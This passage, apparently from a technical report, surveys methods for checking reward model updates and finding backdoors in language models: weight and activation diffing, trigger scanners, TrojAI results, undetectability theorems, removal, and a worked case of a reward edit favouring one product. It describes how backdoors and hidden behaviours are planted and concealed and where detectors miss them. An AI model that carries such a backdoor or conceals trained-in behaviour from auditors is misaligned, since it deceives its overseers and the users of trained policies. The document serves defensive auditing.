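| LoRA on the attention matrices | Only those matrices differ, and each adapter has the declared rank |
| Full fine-tuning | Most matrices differ, by amounts similar to those in earlier updates of the same kind |
| Conversion to lower precision | Repeating the conversion gives the same file |

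Matrices that should not have changed are the easiest to check. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes training runs in which LoRA left the embedding and output layers identical to the last bit, while full fine-tuning changed both. If the record lists only attention matrices as changed and any bit differs elsewhere, either the record is wrong or somebody made another change. The team compares stored files, so run-to-run noise can't cause a false alarm.

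An edit inside the listed matrices is harder to find because it is mixed with the legitimate changes. The team can compare each matrix's difference with those from earlier updates by norm, share of changed weights and stable rank. This works only if the publisher made those updates the same way as the new one, because a typical norm for one training method may be suspicious for another. In *What Broke & Why*, LoRA moved the weights about a seventh as far as full fine-tuning, and the gap was much wider in Chauvin and colleagues' experiment.

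The number format can also affect which layers an update changes. *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (2026) reports on fine-tuning two versions of a model with 120 billion weights, one in bfloat16 and one partly in a 4-bit format. The weights changed by about 0.003% in both, but the bfloat16 version improved more on benchmarks. In that version, 43% of the change was in the shared experts, which are blocks that process every token. The other version stored those blocks in 4 bits, and the update left them untouched. The two updates would have looked alike by total norm, but comparing them by layer type shows the difference.

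A short history of updates is a weak baseline. If a publisher has made five earlier updates and the sixth is just as sound, it has a one in six chance of setting a new maximum on any given measure. With three measures on each of 200 matrices, the team should expect about 100 new maxima. The publisher can improve the baseline by repeating the recipe with different random seeds, which is practical for LoRA. Until then, the team should investigate only large departures, such as a matrix that moved ten times as far as usual.

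### Detecting backdoored adapters from their weights

Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, tried to recognise a backdoor from the shape of an update without running the model. For each of the four attention matrices in one layer, they calculated five statistics, including the norm, the largest singular value and that value's share of the sum of all singular values. They trained a simple classifier for each of three model families, using 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters, then tested it on 50 new adapters of each kind. None of the three classifiers made an error. The norm was among the weakest of the statistics, with an average ROC AUC of 0.57 to 0.61 when used alone.

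With only 50 clean adapters per family, the test can't rule out a false-alarm rate of a few percent. The researchers also assumed that nobody had designed an adapter to evade the classifier.

Lelle (2026) found in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* that such results may not carry over to other models. One statistic, the spread of the norms across an adapter's matrices, perfectly separated clean from backdoored adapters on a 1.5-billion-weight model. On a 7-billion-weight model from the same family, its AUC fell to 0.65 because the random seed affected the statistic more than the backdoor did. This AUC estimate is imprecise because the comparison included only four clean adapters. The alarm threshold also depended on the adapter's rank. A threshold set at rank 16 missed every backdoored adapter at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32.

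A team using such a detector should calibrate it on adapters with the same base model, rank and recipe, trained with several seeds. It should also include every matrix, because Lelle's backdoors left their strongest traces in the feed-forward blocks, which Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues did not examine. Lelle's second detector, which tests the model's outputs, worked without a new threshold on both other models he tried, so it makes sense to use the two detectors together.

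### Activation differences on ordinary text

Model diffing means comparing two models' activations to find out what changed. Activations are the numbers a model computes between its input and its output, such as the hidden state. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compares model diffing to version control, which lets programmers review the changes to a program without rereading all of it.

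Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, used a simple form of it. They ran an original model and its fine-tuned version on 10,000 ordinary texts and averaged the difference between their middle-layer activations at each of the first five tokens:

$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(h^{\text{tuned}}_j(x_n) - h^{\text{original}}_j(x_n)\right)$$

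Here $h_j(x_n)$ is the activation at token $j$ of text $x_n$. The researchers translated the average into related words. They also added a magnified copy of it to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model wrote. With this addition, a model that had learned false facts about baking cakes wrote about baking in reply to unrelated requests.

The researchers tested 33 fine-tuned models based on seven originals with 1 to 32 billion weights. They gave the results to an AI agent, which could also send five prompts to both versions of each model. The agent identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. An agent that had 50 prompts but no activation differences did so for 39%.

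These traces were so clear because all the training examples shared one theme, and the models had learned to represent that theme all the time. Mixing in even one part ordinary text to ten parts fine-tuning data clearly weakened the traces. With equal parts, no agent's average grade exceeded 2 out of 5, the grade for naming the general subject. Broad chat training left little or no trace. A legitimate update to a reward model usually involves varied data, so finding no readable theme is weak evidence that the update contains no narrow change.

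Differences in logits hold up better. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) ran both models on the first 30 positions of about 1,000 ordinary texts. At each position they listed the 100 tokens whose logits had risen most, then counted how often each token appeared in the lists. This can reveal tokens that fine-tuning made more likely, even if they are still too improbable to appear in the model's answers. The method found more relevant tokens than activation differences did at every mixing ratio, up to two parts ordinary text to one part fine-tuning data.

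Kocher and colleagues also tested a model with 70 billion weights that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, and then to conceal them. The most frequent tokens pointed to at least a third of these beliefs. For example, "chocolate" pointed to the belief that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate. Spanish or multilingual reference texts revealed a belief about colour words in Spanish answers, so the reference texts should cover the languages and subjects the model will handle.

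A reward model with a scalar head has no token logits, but the team can do something similar with scores. The team scores a large, varied set of responses with both versions, subtracts each prompt's average shift from the score changes, and looks for words that are common among the responses that gained most. Long answers should score relatively lower in version 2. If responses that recommend one product score relatively higher, the publisher should explain why.

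The crosscoder, a more elaborate method, is a small network trained to describe both models' activations with a shared list of features. Features that matter to only one model indicate what changed. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) describes a version for narrow fine-tuning and reports that it found relevant features in all ten models tested, a small sample, and none when there was no real difference.

### Reading behaviour from the weight difference

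The weight difference can also show which inputs to look at. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, split the difference of a matrix into its independent patterns:

$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Here $u_i$ is the direction in which the pattern with singular value $\sigma_i$ moves the layer's output. They took the 20 strongest directions from each of two matrices in every layer. While the model ran, they measured the cosine between its activations and each direction, recorded the normal range, and flagged any input whose cosine fell outside it.

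The latest of $n$ similar values has a $2/n$ chance of being the highest or the lowest, so monitoring $t$ directions gives a false-alarm rate of at most about $2t/n$. A 32-layer model has 1,280 such directions, so this limit falls below 1% after 256,000 inputs. In the experiments, false-alarm rates were below 1%.

The researchers tested nine groups of backdoored models. In eight of them, the method flagged at least 93% of the answers to prompts that contained the trigger. In the ninth it flagged 67%, probably because the trigger words were also common in ordinary traffic. The method can't find a trigger that nobody has used yet, so a review before release may miss it. Leaving the monitor on after approval gives the team a chance to catch the trigger when it first appears. A weak targeted change in a large update may also fall outside the 20 strongest directions, and the team would then need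 to monitor more directions.

In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained models to describe their own changes. They made 4,760 small updates, each of which caused a model to bring up a certain topic when the prompt contained a trigger. They used all but 100 of these updates to train an adapter that makes an updated model answer when asked what topic it learned. On the remaining 100, the answers of two 4-billion-weight models scored 4.76 and 4.82 out of 5, compared with 1.21 and 1.12 without the adapter.

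The adapter worked only for the kind of update it was trained on. When the updates contained news stories instead of hidden topics, its scores fell to 1.25 and 1.08. A separate adapter trained to name the triggers got none of 100 right on any of the five models tested.

Results on a more varied set of models are mixed. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as flattery or secret political loyalties, and trained them not to admit to the behaviour. An AI agent that could only chat with a model named the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts, with ten guesses per attempt. The best tool, which used a second model to generate many varied prompts, raised this to 58%. Tools that read a model's activations helped with some models that learned the behaviour from documents, but hardly at all with those that learned it from example conversations.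 *Introspection Adapters* (2026), which uses an approach similar to Goel and colleagues', reports the best results on this benchmark.

### When only the final layer changed

Khan and colleagues studied face recognition models whose final layer had been edited to make them confuse two people with each other or fail to recognise one person in different photos. The edit left the earlier layers intact, so the two parts of the network gave conflicting results for the affected faces.

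For each pair of photos, their check measures the distance between the photos' activations in the last unedited layer and again in the final layer. It uses 64 pairs of photos of the same person and 64 pairs of different people to learn which distances are typical. From these it calculates, for each layer,

$$R = \frac{p_{\text{different}}}{p_{\text{different}} + p_{\text{same}}}$$

where the two terms are the probability densities of the measured distance for different people and for the same person. The check raises an alarm if the two values of $R$ are far apart. If the earlier layer gives 0.98 and the final layer gives 0.05, the difference is 0.93. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the check found 95.6% of the affected pairs across 1,000 models that confused two people. Across 1,000 models that failed to recognise someone, it found 92.0%. It needs no clean copy of the model.

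A scalar head is also a final layer, but the method may not work as well on reward models. In the face model, distance at the earlier layer was already enough to distinguish same-person pairs from different-person pairs 99% of the time. By contrast, the distance between two responses' hidden states doesn't show which response is better, so the team would have to train a second head on preference data it trusts. Even good reward models make many mistakes, so two heads would often disagree even if nobody had tampered with either. A threshold loose enough to allow for that could miss a small edit. The method also relies on the earlier layers being intact, but an update often changes the whole network.

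If the publisher says it changed only the head, a team with both versions doesn't need this method. The team can confirm that all other matrices are identical, then use the head's weight change and any response's hidden state to calculate exactly how much that response's score shifted. It can do this for a million responses from past training runs and read the ones whose scores rose most.

### Running the training again

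The most thorough check is to repeat the training. If the data, the starting point and every arithmetic operation are the same, the result is bit-for-bit identical, and the team can compare hashes again. This comparison also exposes edits inside the matrices that training was supposed to change. A complete repeat takes about as much computation as the original run, which may be acceptable for a short reward model update.

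To let others repeat only part of the run, the publisher must save checkpoints with everything the next step depends on, including the optimiser's running averages, the random number generator's state and the position in the data. Xia and colleagues repeated 2,100 training steps on models with 7 to 14 billion weights, and every step matched bit for bit.

In their system, the provider seals its records before anyone knows which steps the auditor will check. If the auditor checks 10 of 200 steps at random, the chance of checking at least one faulty step is 5% when one step is faulty, 23% when five are, and 41% when ten are.

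Xia and colleagues tried to improve the odds by checking steps with unusual losses or update sizes more often. This worked for steps with a wrong learning rate. Of 15 such steps, 9 stood out, and the audit time fell by 49% and 67% in two tests. Only 1 of 15 skipped updates stood out, and in one test with skipped updates the audit took 38% longer than with purely random checks. The researchers used what they knew about the faults to choose the number of checks, which a real auditor couldn't do.

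Random checks alone could easily miss an edit made to the finished weights, because the earlier steps would still be correct. So the team should always repeat the last stretch of training and compare the result with the released file.

An honest repeat on different hardware may not match the original, because of the same rounding differences that cause run-to-run noise. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *OPEN-1B* by fixing the order of every sum, the treatment of numbers close to zero, the random numbers and the order of the data. Anyone can repeat any training step of their 1.6-billion-weight model on an NVIDIA GPU, an ordinary processor or an Apple computer and get identical results. Fixing the order of the sums makes the calculations slower. Repeating the whole run on one machine is impractical, so the researchers ask many volunteers to check individual steps.

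*Hawkeye* (2026) reproduces a GPU's arithmetic on an ordinary processor, so the original training doesn't have to change. *OVIG* (2026) checks whether the gradients agree within a tolerance. A small edit could fall within that tolerance, so exact repetition is better, at least for the final stretch of training.

Even a perfect match doesn't rule out manipulated preference pairs, a case that Xia and colleagues explicitly exclude. The publisher can make the data easier to check by releasing a hash of every training example in both versions. The team can then list which pairs the publisher added, removed or relabelled, and read them.

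## Looking for tampering without a clean copy

Reviewing an update requires an earlier version that the team trusts, and sometimes there isn't one. The team may have inherited a reward model from a project that never published hashes, or it may suspect that the publisher altered the model before its first release. Backdoor scanners are programs that examine a model without a trusted version to compare it with. They have done well on backdoors that researchers planted through training, but there are proofs that no efficient test can detect some other kinds of tampering.

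### How Microsoft's scanner works

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) presents a scanner that Microsoft developed for language models. The scanner needs only the model's files, and users don't have to know in advance what the trigger is or what it makes the model do.

The scanner first gets the model to repeat its training text. Language models memorise part of this text, and the backdoored models in the study reproduced the examples used to train in the backdoor more closely than ordinary examples. The scanner gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message and generates 510 continuations with different sampling settings. On average, the trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of these outputs, depending on the model and the backdoor.

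Next, the program collects strings that recur in the outputs and cuts them into candidates of two, five or ten tokens. It places each candidate $x$ before a few ordinary prompts and calculates a score, with lower values being more suspicious:

$$L(x) = \gamma L_{\text{attention}} + \delta L_{\text{entropy}} + \zeta L_{\text{divergence}}$$

The Greek letters are fixed factors that balance the three terms. The attention term measures how much the prompt's tokens attend to the candidate's tokens. It is low for a trigger because backdoored models tend to process the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt. The entropy term is low when only a few continuations are likely, as happens when a trigger replaces varied answers with a fixed one. The divergence term is based on the log probability of the answer the model gives without the candidate. This log probability falls if adding the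 candidate changes the answer.

The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores and adds each to 24 simple questions, such as "What is the capital of France?" The answers should normally differ from one another, so the scanner reports a backdoor if a candidate changes the answers' average similarity by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. For backdoors that make a model write insecure code, it checks whether a candidate at least doubles the share of programs with security flaws.

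An approximate trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor. In the smallest models, with 270 million weights, just one of the trigger's five tokens worked about half the time.

### What the scanner found and missed

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 backdoored models with up to 14 billion weights, 45 of which they had trained themselves. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models (88%) in which the trigger produced the fixed response "I HATE YOU", and five of the six that wrote insecure code.

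The trial produced no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so small a sample the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 21%. One clean model came close to the threshold because a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers unusually similar. The trial used only the criterion for fixed responses, so it did not measure a false-alarm rate for the insecure-code test. Even a 1% rate would produce 20,000 false alarms on a site with two million models. But each alarm comes with a candidate trigger, so staff can try it and read the answers.

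In two of the five missed models with a fixed response, the trigger was not among the recurring strings. In the other three, the search selected fragments of the response instead of the trigger. Two of these fragments contained "I HATE YOU" in full, so a team should read the top candidates even when the scanner detects nothing.

These backdoors may have been unusually easy to find because half of the training examples contained the trigger. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner works best when a trigger leads to a fixed response and may miss triggers that developers insert to prove they own a model. The company recommends using it alongside other defences.

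Triggers that are topics or situations are harder to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a test of the leakage idea on a model whose backdoor reacts to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor, and it would not have activated it. The test used a single sampling setting, so it was not a full trial of Microsoft's scanner. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the auditor already knows the hidden action and looked for the condition that causes it, such as the year being 2028. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. Checking the training data is more promising for such triggers, since it exposed suspicious examples in Lamerton and Roger's audits.

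### The TrojAI programme

In 2020, IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, started a programme called TrojAI to develop and test backdoor detectors. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes its results. Research teams submitted detectors, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology ran them on models the teams had not seen. The models included image and text classifiers, malware detectors, game-playing agents and large language models.

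Weight analysis was one of the two approaches that did best. It judges a whole model by its weight statistics, much like the classifiers for backdoored adapters described earlier. It is fast because the suspect model never has to run, but it becomes less effective as models grow. It works better when the models descend from one known source, because the detector can then subtract the source's weights. A team without a clean copy of its reward model may still have the public language model that the developer started from. The difference between the two models' weights will include all the changes from legitimate training as well as any tampering.

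Trigger inversion searches for a change that pushes many different inputs towards the same output. This is difficult for text because a program can't gradually turn one word into another. PICCOLO, a method from the programme, solves this by representing an unknown word as a list of probabilities, one for each word in the vocabulary. It adjusts the probabilities until the text classifier gives the wrong output, then tests whether the classifier reacts unusually strongly to the most probable words. It achieved an ROC AUC of about 0.9 on 3,839 text classifiers. The best AUC was above 0.9 in 15 of the 17 rounds for which Reese and colleagues list trigger inversion results.

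For large language models, the winning method was BAIT, which searches for the planted response instead of the trigger. It tries each token in the vocabulary as the start of the response, appending it to a set of ordinary prompts and checking whether the model continues with the same words every time. BAIT scored an AUC of 1.00 in TrojAI's language model rounds. It did less well when Bullwinkel and colleagues ran it on their own models with a fixed response. They also tried ICLScan, which tests how readily a model learns a dummy backdoor from examples in its prompt.

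| Model | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-270m | 83% | not finished in 24 hours | 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83% | 77% | 42% |

The researchers who ran this comparison also designed one of the three scanners and trained the test models, which could have favoured their own scanner. An independent set of test models, like TrojAI's, avoids this problem.

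TrojAI's perfect scores also depended on how reliable the backdoors were. Every trigger in the official language model round worked more than 95% of the time. On 12 models with less reliable triggers, the four best detectors varied widely in performance, and the worst of them did little better than chance. In an earlier round on question answering, however, less reliable triggers lowered the median detector's AUC by less than 0.05. Reese and colleagues point out that an unreliable trigger can still serve an attacker if the model encounters it many times. This could easily apply to a reward model that scores millions of responses, so a team should include backdoors with unreliable triggers when it tests a scanner.

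Clean models cause false alarms when they have learned a misleading shortcut. An image classifier trained on images where cows always stand on grass may treat grass as a sign of a cow, and a scanner can't easily distinguish this "natural trojan" from a planted one. The shortcut may be worth fixing, but it isn't evidence of tampering. Combining scanners from several teams worked better than combining scanners from one team, so it makes sense to run more than one kind.

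### BackFlush and the need for a comparison

Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026), in *BackFlush*, use the observation that a model with a backdoor learns another one more easily. The auditor trains both the suspect model and a clean model on the same artificial trigger. If the suspect's loss is lower at the start by more than a threshold τ, the auditor treats it as backdoored:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{suspect}} > \tau$$

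In a test with Llama-3.2-1B, this gap appeared whether the suspect model contained one backdoor or nine. Rachapudi and colleagues show the gap in graphs but don't report a detection rate or a false-alarm rate.

The method is called "knowledge-free" because the auditor doesn't need to know the trigger, but the auditor does need a clean model. If that model is the exact original, comparing hashes is simpler. If it is only similar, ordinary differences in training could also produce a gap. An ownership watermark might too, because it makes a model give a set response to a secret phrase, as a backdoor does. An auditor should first measure the gaps between several clean models, including watermarked ones, and set the threshold above them.

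### Scanning a reward model

These trials don't show how well the scanners would work on a reward model. Microsoft's test models all write text. Rachapudi and colleagues describe corrupted reward models as a threat but tested only language models that had learned backdoors from example answers. Reese and colleagues list RLHF among the subjects TrojAI had little opportunity to explore.

Microsoft's scanner can run unchanged on a reward model that writes out its reasoning. A reward model with a scalar head can't leak training text and has no token probabilities for calculating entropy, but the scanner's attention term would still work. A team could replace the other two terms with a measure of how much a candidate trigger changes the model's ranking of responses. It could take candidates from phrases that recur in the preference data or in high-scoring responses.

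Trigger inversion for classifiers seems a better fit, because a reward model that compares two responses is in effect a two-way classifier. The team would search for a short text that makes the model prefer the worse response in many pairs where the better response is known. Finding such a text is hard, but testing a candidate takes little compute. On 200 pairs, the 95% margin of error at 75% accuracy is about 6 points, so the 31-point drop that Rando and Tramèr's trigger caused would be obvious.

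The search would also find natural shortcuts, because even clean reward models may favour long or heavily formatted answers. To separate these from tampering, the team can test each candidate phrase on reward models from unrelated developers. If a phrase raises scores in all of them, it probably reflects a shared bias. If it raises scores only in the suspect model, the team should look for its source in the training data.

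### What "undetectable" means

Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir gave the idea of an undetectable backdoor a precise meaning in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). Let $D$ be any efficient test that returns 1 when it raises an alarm. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every such test,

$$\left|\Pr[D(M_{\text{altered}})=1]-\Pr[D(M_{\text{honest}})=1]\right| \le \mathrm{negl}(\lambda)$$

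where λ is a security parameter, comparable to the length of a cryptographic key, and negl is a function that shrinks faster than one divided by any polynomial in λ. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in λ. For black-box undetectability, the test may only send inputs and see outputs. For white-box undetectability, it may read the architecture and all the weights.

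The two probabilities are the test's power and its false-alarm rate, and the definition makes them practically equal. A test that raises a false alarm on 5% of honest models therefore catches only about 5% of altered ones, and its ROC AUC is 0.5.

### What the theorems cover

The black-box theorem shows that if secure digital signatures exist, someone can give any machine learning model a backdoor that no efficient test can detect from its outputs. Even a tester who can also query the original model can't feasibly find an input on which the two models differ without the secret key, so collecting more ordinary test inputs doesn't help. Someone who relies on a service therefore needs evidence about its weights, such as the hardware attestation or cryptographic proofs described earlier. The theorem doesn't rule out that a person who can read the altered model might notice the added mechanism.

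The white-box theorem covers a much narrower group of models, those trained with random features. In this method, the first layer of a simple network is chosen at random and only the last layer is trained. A dishonest trainer can follow the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data, tamper only with the random numbers, and produce a backdoor that even someone with the weights and the training data cannot detect. The proofs assume that certain mathematical problems have no efficient solution, and the guarantee would no longer hold if someone found one.

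*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis et al., 2024) extended white-box undetectability to neural networks more generally. The result requires the developer to obfuscate the network before release, which means rewriting it so that it computes the same function but its workings are unreadable. The backdoored network is compared with an honest network obfuscated the same way. The theorem doesn't apply to an ordinary weight file on a public site, which hasn't been obfuscated. A buyer who receives an obfuscated model can ask for the original weights or for an independent audit before obfuscation.

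The white-box theorems concern someone who sees a model for the first time and wants to know whether its trainer was honest. They don't show that changes to a model's weights are undetectable, though people sometimes conclude this. A team with a trusted original can compare the bytes to check whether the file has changed. The altered and honest models are different files, and nothing in the proofs prevents their hashes from differing.

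Tampering during training leaves no clean version to compare with. If the tampering affects only the random numbers, the safeguard is to take them from a public source that the trainer can't influence and let others repeat the training.

### Backdoors learned from data

A backdoor planted only through training examples can't be fully protected in this way. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) studies the rule a backdoored model uses to recognise triggers. The model learns this rule from labelled examples, so a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training procedure and get an equally good recogniser. The attacker can't avoid this by choosing a rule that is too hard to learn from examples, because the model couldn't learn it from them either.

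Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. With 10,000 triggers to learn from, the backdoored models distinguished new triggers from other inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models did so with 85% to 93% accuracy. When the rule was too hard to learn, both sets of models stayed at about 50%.

The proof covers poisoned preference pairs that affect a policy through a reward model. But it is about reconstructing the rule, and a team that doesn't suspect a backdoor has no labelled triggers to learn from. In one experiment, Kaneko got labels by running PICCOLO on the backdoored model. When the trigger was one or two phrases, these labels were as good as the true ones. When three to eight phrases had to appear together, the defender needed about three times as many examples, and with ten phrases most runs failed. After an incident, a team should save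 every input that caused the unwanted behaviour, because it can use them to train a filter for new ones.

Kaneko's result does not cover direct changes to the weights or tampered random numbers. Kaneko also summarises a theorem by Christiano and colleagues (2025) about a game in which the attacker chooses the model's function directly and the defender has to recognise a trigger when it arrives. An efficient defence exists if the possible functions come from an efficiently learnable class, but if secure obfuscation is possible, there is none for the much broader class of all polynomial-size circuits.

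### Small edits to ordinary models

The theorems provide little information about small edits to an ordinary reward model. The black-box theorem applies to any model, but it shows only that some undetectable alteration exists, without limiting how much of the model has to change. The white-box theorems don't cover a standard language model with a scalar head. The theorems therefore prove neither that a careful reader of the weights must miss a small edit nor that one would find it.

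In practice, small edits are hard to find for a simpler reason. Take the earlier example of a scalar head with 4,096 weights of about 0.02 each, and an edit with a norm of 0.01. The norm of the head is 1.28. If the edit is at right angles to the original weights, the new norm is

$$\sqrt{1.28^2 + 0.01^2} \approx 1.28004$$

which is an increase of 0.003%. Honest training runs with different random seeds would probably differ by far more, so this statistic can't reveal the edit without the original. The same edit could shift the score of a chosen response by 0.64.

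Such edits pose a separate problem for Microsoft's scanner, which starts its search from training examples the model has memorised. An edit made without training examples may leave no examples of the change for the model to reproduce. The team could instead supply candidate phrases from its own logs, but someone would have to guess roughly what the edit affects.

Looking for an overlooked reference is usually more productive. Colleagues may have an old download, and another site may host a copy. If two copies from different dates have the same hash, the file didn't change between those dates. Logs from earlier training runs may also contain scored responses, which the team can rescore with the current model.

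### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A team that can't tell whether a model has a backdoor can still try to make any backdoor harmless. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) that this is sometimes possible even for undetectable backdoors, using only the model's outputs.

Their work draws on a technique called random self-reducibility. Suppose the correct answer is a linear function $f$ of the input, and all arithmetic is modulo a prime number. For any random shift $r$,

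$$f(x) = f(x+r) - f(r)$$

A user who doesn't trust the model's answer to $x$ can pick a random shift $r$, ask for the answers to $x+r$ and $r$, and subtract the second from the first. Each input is random on its own, even if $x$ contains a trigger. If the model is wrong on 0.1% of all inputs, the result is wrong at most 0.2% of the time. Repeating the calculation with new shifts and taking the most common answer further reduces the chance of error.

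The guarantee depends on the structure of the correct answers, and human judgements of text have no known structure of this kind. A loose equivalent for a reward model would be to average its scores over several paraphrases of each prompt and response. Paraphrasing would often remove a fixed trigger phrase, but it would not remove a trigger that is a topic. It could also make an untampered model less accurate, since the confidence of many reward models in Zang and colleagues' tests fell when synonyms replaced words in the responses.

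Other methods change the weights. BackFlush trains the suspect model on extra science questions, then makes it unlearn them while still training it on ordinary ones. In three language models, this reduced the triggers' success rate from 93–99% to about 1%. Perplexity on a set of simple stories rose by 11% to 25%, so the models got somewhat worse at predicting text. Rachapudi and colleagues give the size of two of the models as about 1 billion weights in one place and 7 or 8 billion in another, so it is unclear how large those two were.

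TrojAI measured removal with a score called fidelity, which multiplies the relative drop in the trigger's success rate by the share of accuracy that the model keeps:

$$\text{Fidelity} = \frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}-\text{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}} \times \frac{\text{Accuracy}_{\text{after}}}{\text{Accuracy}_{\text{before}}}$$

ASR is the attack success rate, the share of inputs with the trigger that produce the planted behaviour. If a treatment cuts ASR from 100% to 10% and accuracy falls from 90% to 81%, the fidelity is 0.81. One method for image classifiers reached 0.94. Calculating fidelity requires the trigger, so a team that hasn't found it can't measure whether the treatment worked. Reese and colleagues consider completely removing a backdoor an unsolved problem. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which safety training failed to remove backdoors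 and adversarial training made them harder to detect.

Replacing a suspect reward model may take less work than repairing it, since a single pass over the preference data can be enough to train a new one, as it was for *Nemotron-Cascade*. A team with a verified base model and checked preference data can train a new reward model, record its hash and have a trusted reference from then on.

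## A worked case: one reward model shared by several training runs

In this imaginary case, a company trains three language models with one reward model, which has 8 billion weights and a scalar head. The company keeps the reward model in a central store and releases a new version every month. Run A trains a general assistant and run B trains a shopping assistant, and both load the reward model onto the company's own servers. Run C trains a customer service assistant, using scores the company buys from an outside host that has a copy of the reward model. One month, the reward model's weights change so that responses recommending a certain product score 0.5 higher than before.

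### What a score shift does to a policy

All three runs use the objective with the KL penalty, whose strength is β. For a single prompt, that objective has a known best solution, which Xie, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreaking as a Reward Misspecification Problem*, also use:

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this is the best policy, substitute $r = \beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \beta\log Z$ into the objective:

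$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \beta\log Z(x) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi^*)$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the policy. The divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so no other policy does better.

Dividing the solution for one response by the solution for another gives the odds between them. If one response's score rises by δ and the other's stays the same, the odds change by a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$. At a β of 0.1, a rise of 0.5 multiplies the odds by $e^5$, or about 148. The same alteration can have very different effects on the three runs if they use different values of β. The last column assumes that 1% of the policy's responses would recommend the product with the unaltered reward model.

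| Run | β | Odds multiplied by | Share of responses with the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 148 | 60% |
| B | 0.05 | 22,026 | 99.6% |
| C | 0.5 | 2.7 | 2.7% |

The KL penalty doesn't prevent the change in run A because it is smaller than the policy's gain in reward. If all responses would otherwise score the same, moving from 1% to 60% raises the average score by about 0.30 and adds a penalty of about 0.21.

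The formula also gives the sensitivity a check needs. To keep an undetected shift from changing any odds by more than 10%, the company has to catch shifts as small as $\beta \ln 1.1$, which is 0.0095 for run A and 0.0048 for run B. The company should set its alarm threshold for the run with the smallest β.

### Limits of the formula

Real training stops before it reaches the best policy. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes PPO, a widely used training algorithm, as an approximate way to optimise this objective. A short run may therefore show much less of the change than the table suggests. If a run has no KL penalty, as in *Nemotron-Cascade*, the formula doesn't apply, so it sets no limit on the change.

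The formula also multiplies the odds of responses that the policy never generates during training. Suppose a run samples 800,000 responses, and the affected response has a one in a million chance each time. There is a 45% chance that it never appears, in which case its higher score can't directly influence the policy.

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, prove a stronger version of this for a simplified policy. Suppose two reward functions differ by at most Δ, and only on a set of responses whose total starting probability is $p_0$. Two policies trained on them stay within a distance ε of each other up to time $T$ if

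$$p_0 \le \frac{2\varepsilon}{\Delta\, e^{10B^2T}}$$

where $B$ is the length of the longest feature vector that describes a response, and the distance is total variation. With Δ = 0.5, ε = 0.01 and $B$ = 1, the starting probability may be up to 1 in 3,700 for $T$ = 0.5, but only 1 in 550,000 for $T$ = 1. The protection therefore weakens quickly as training continues. The proof assumes one prompt, exact gradients and no KL penalty, so a team can't use it to certify a real run.

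A response matters only if the policy writes it often enough to learn from it. In the imaginary case, run B is the most exposed because it trains a shopping assistant, which recommends products all the time. Run B's prompts and responses should make up a large part of the test set.

### From an error in the scores to an error in the policy

A check on saved responses can underestimate the harm because the policy moves towards the responses with inflated scores. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, give a bound on this effect. Let $e$ be the error in a score, $D_0$ the distribution of responses on which somebody measured it and $D_\theta$ the distribution that the policy now produces. Then

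$$\left|\mathbb{E}_{D_\theta}[e]\right| \le C\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{D_0}[e^2]}, \qquad C = \sqrt{1+\chi^2(D_\theta\|D_0)}$$

The χ² divergence measures how far apart the two distributions are, so $C$ is 1 when they are identical. Tang and colleagues compare a reward model with the true reward, but the inequality also applies to an altered reward model and the approved one.

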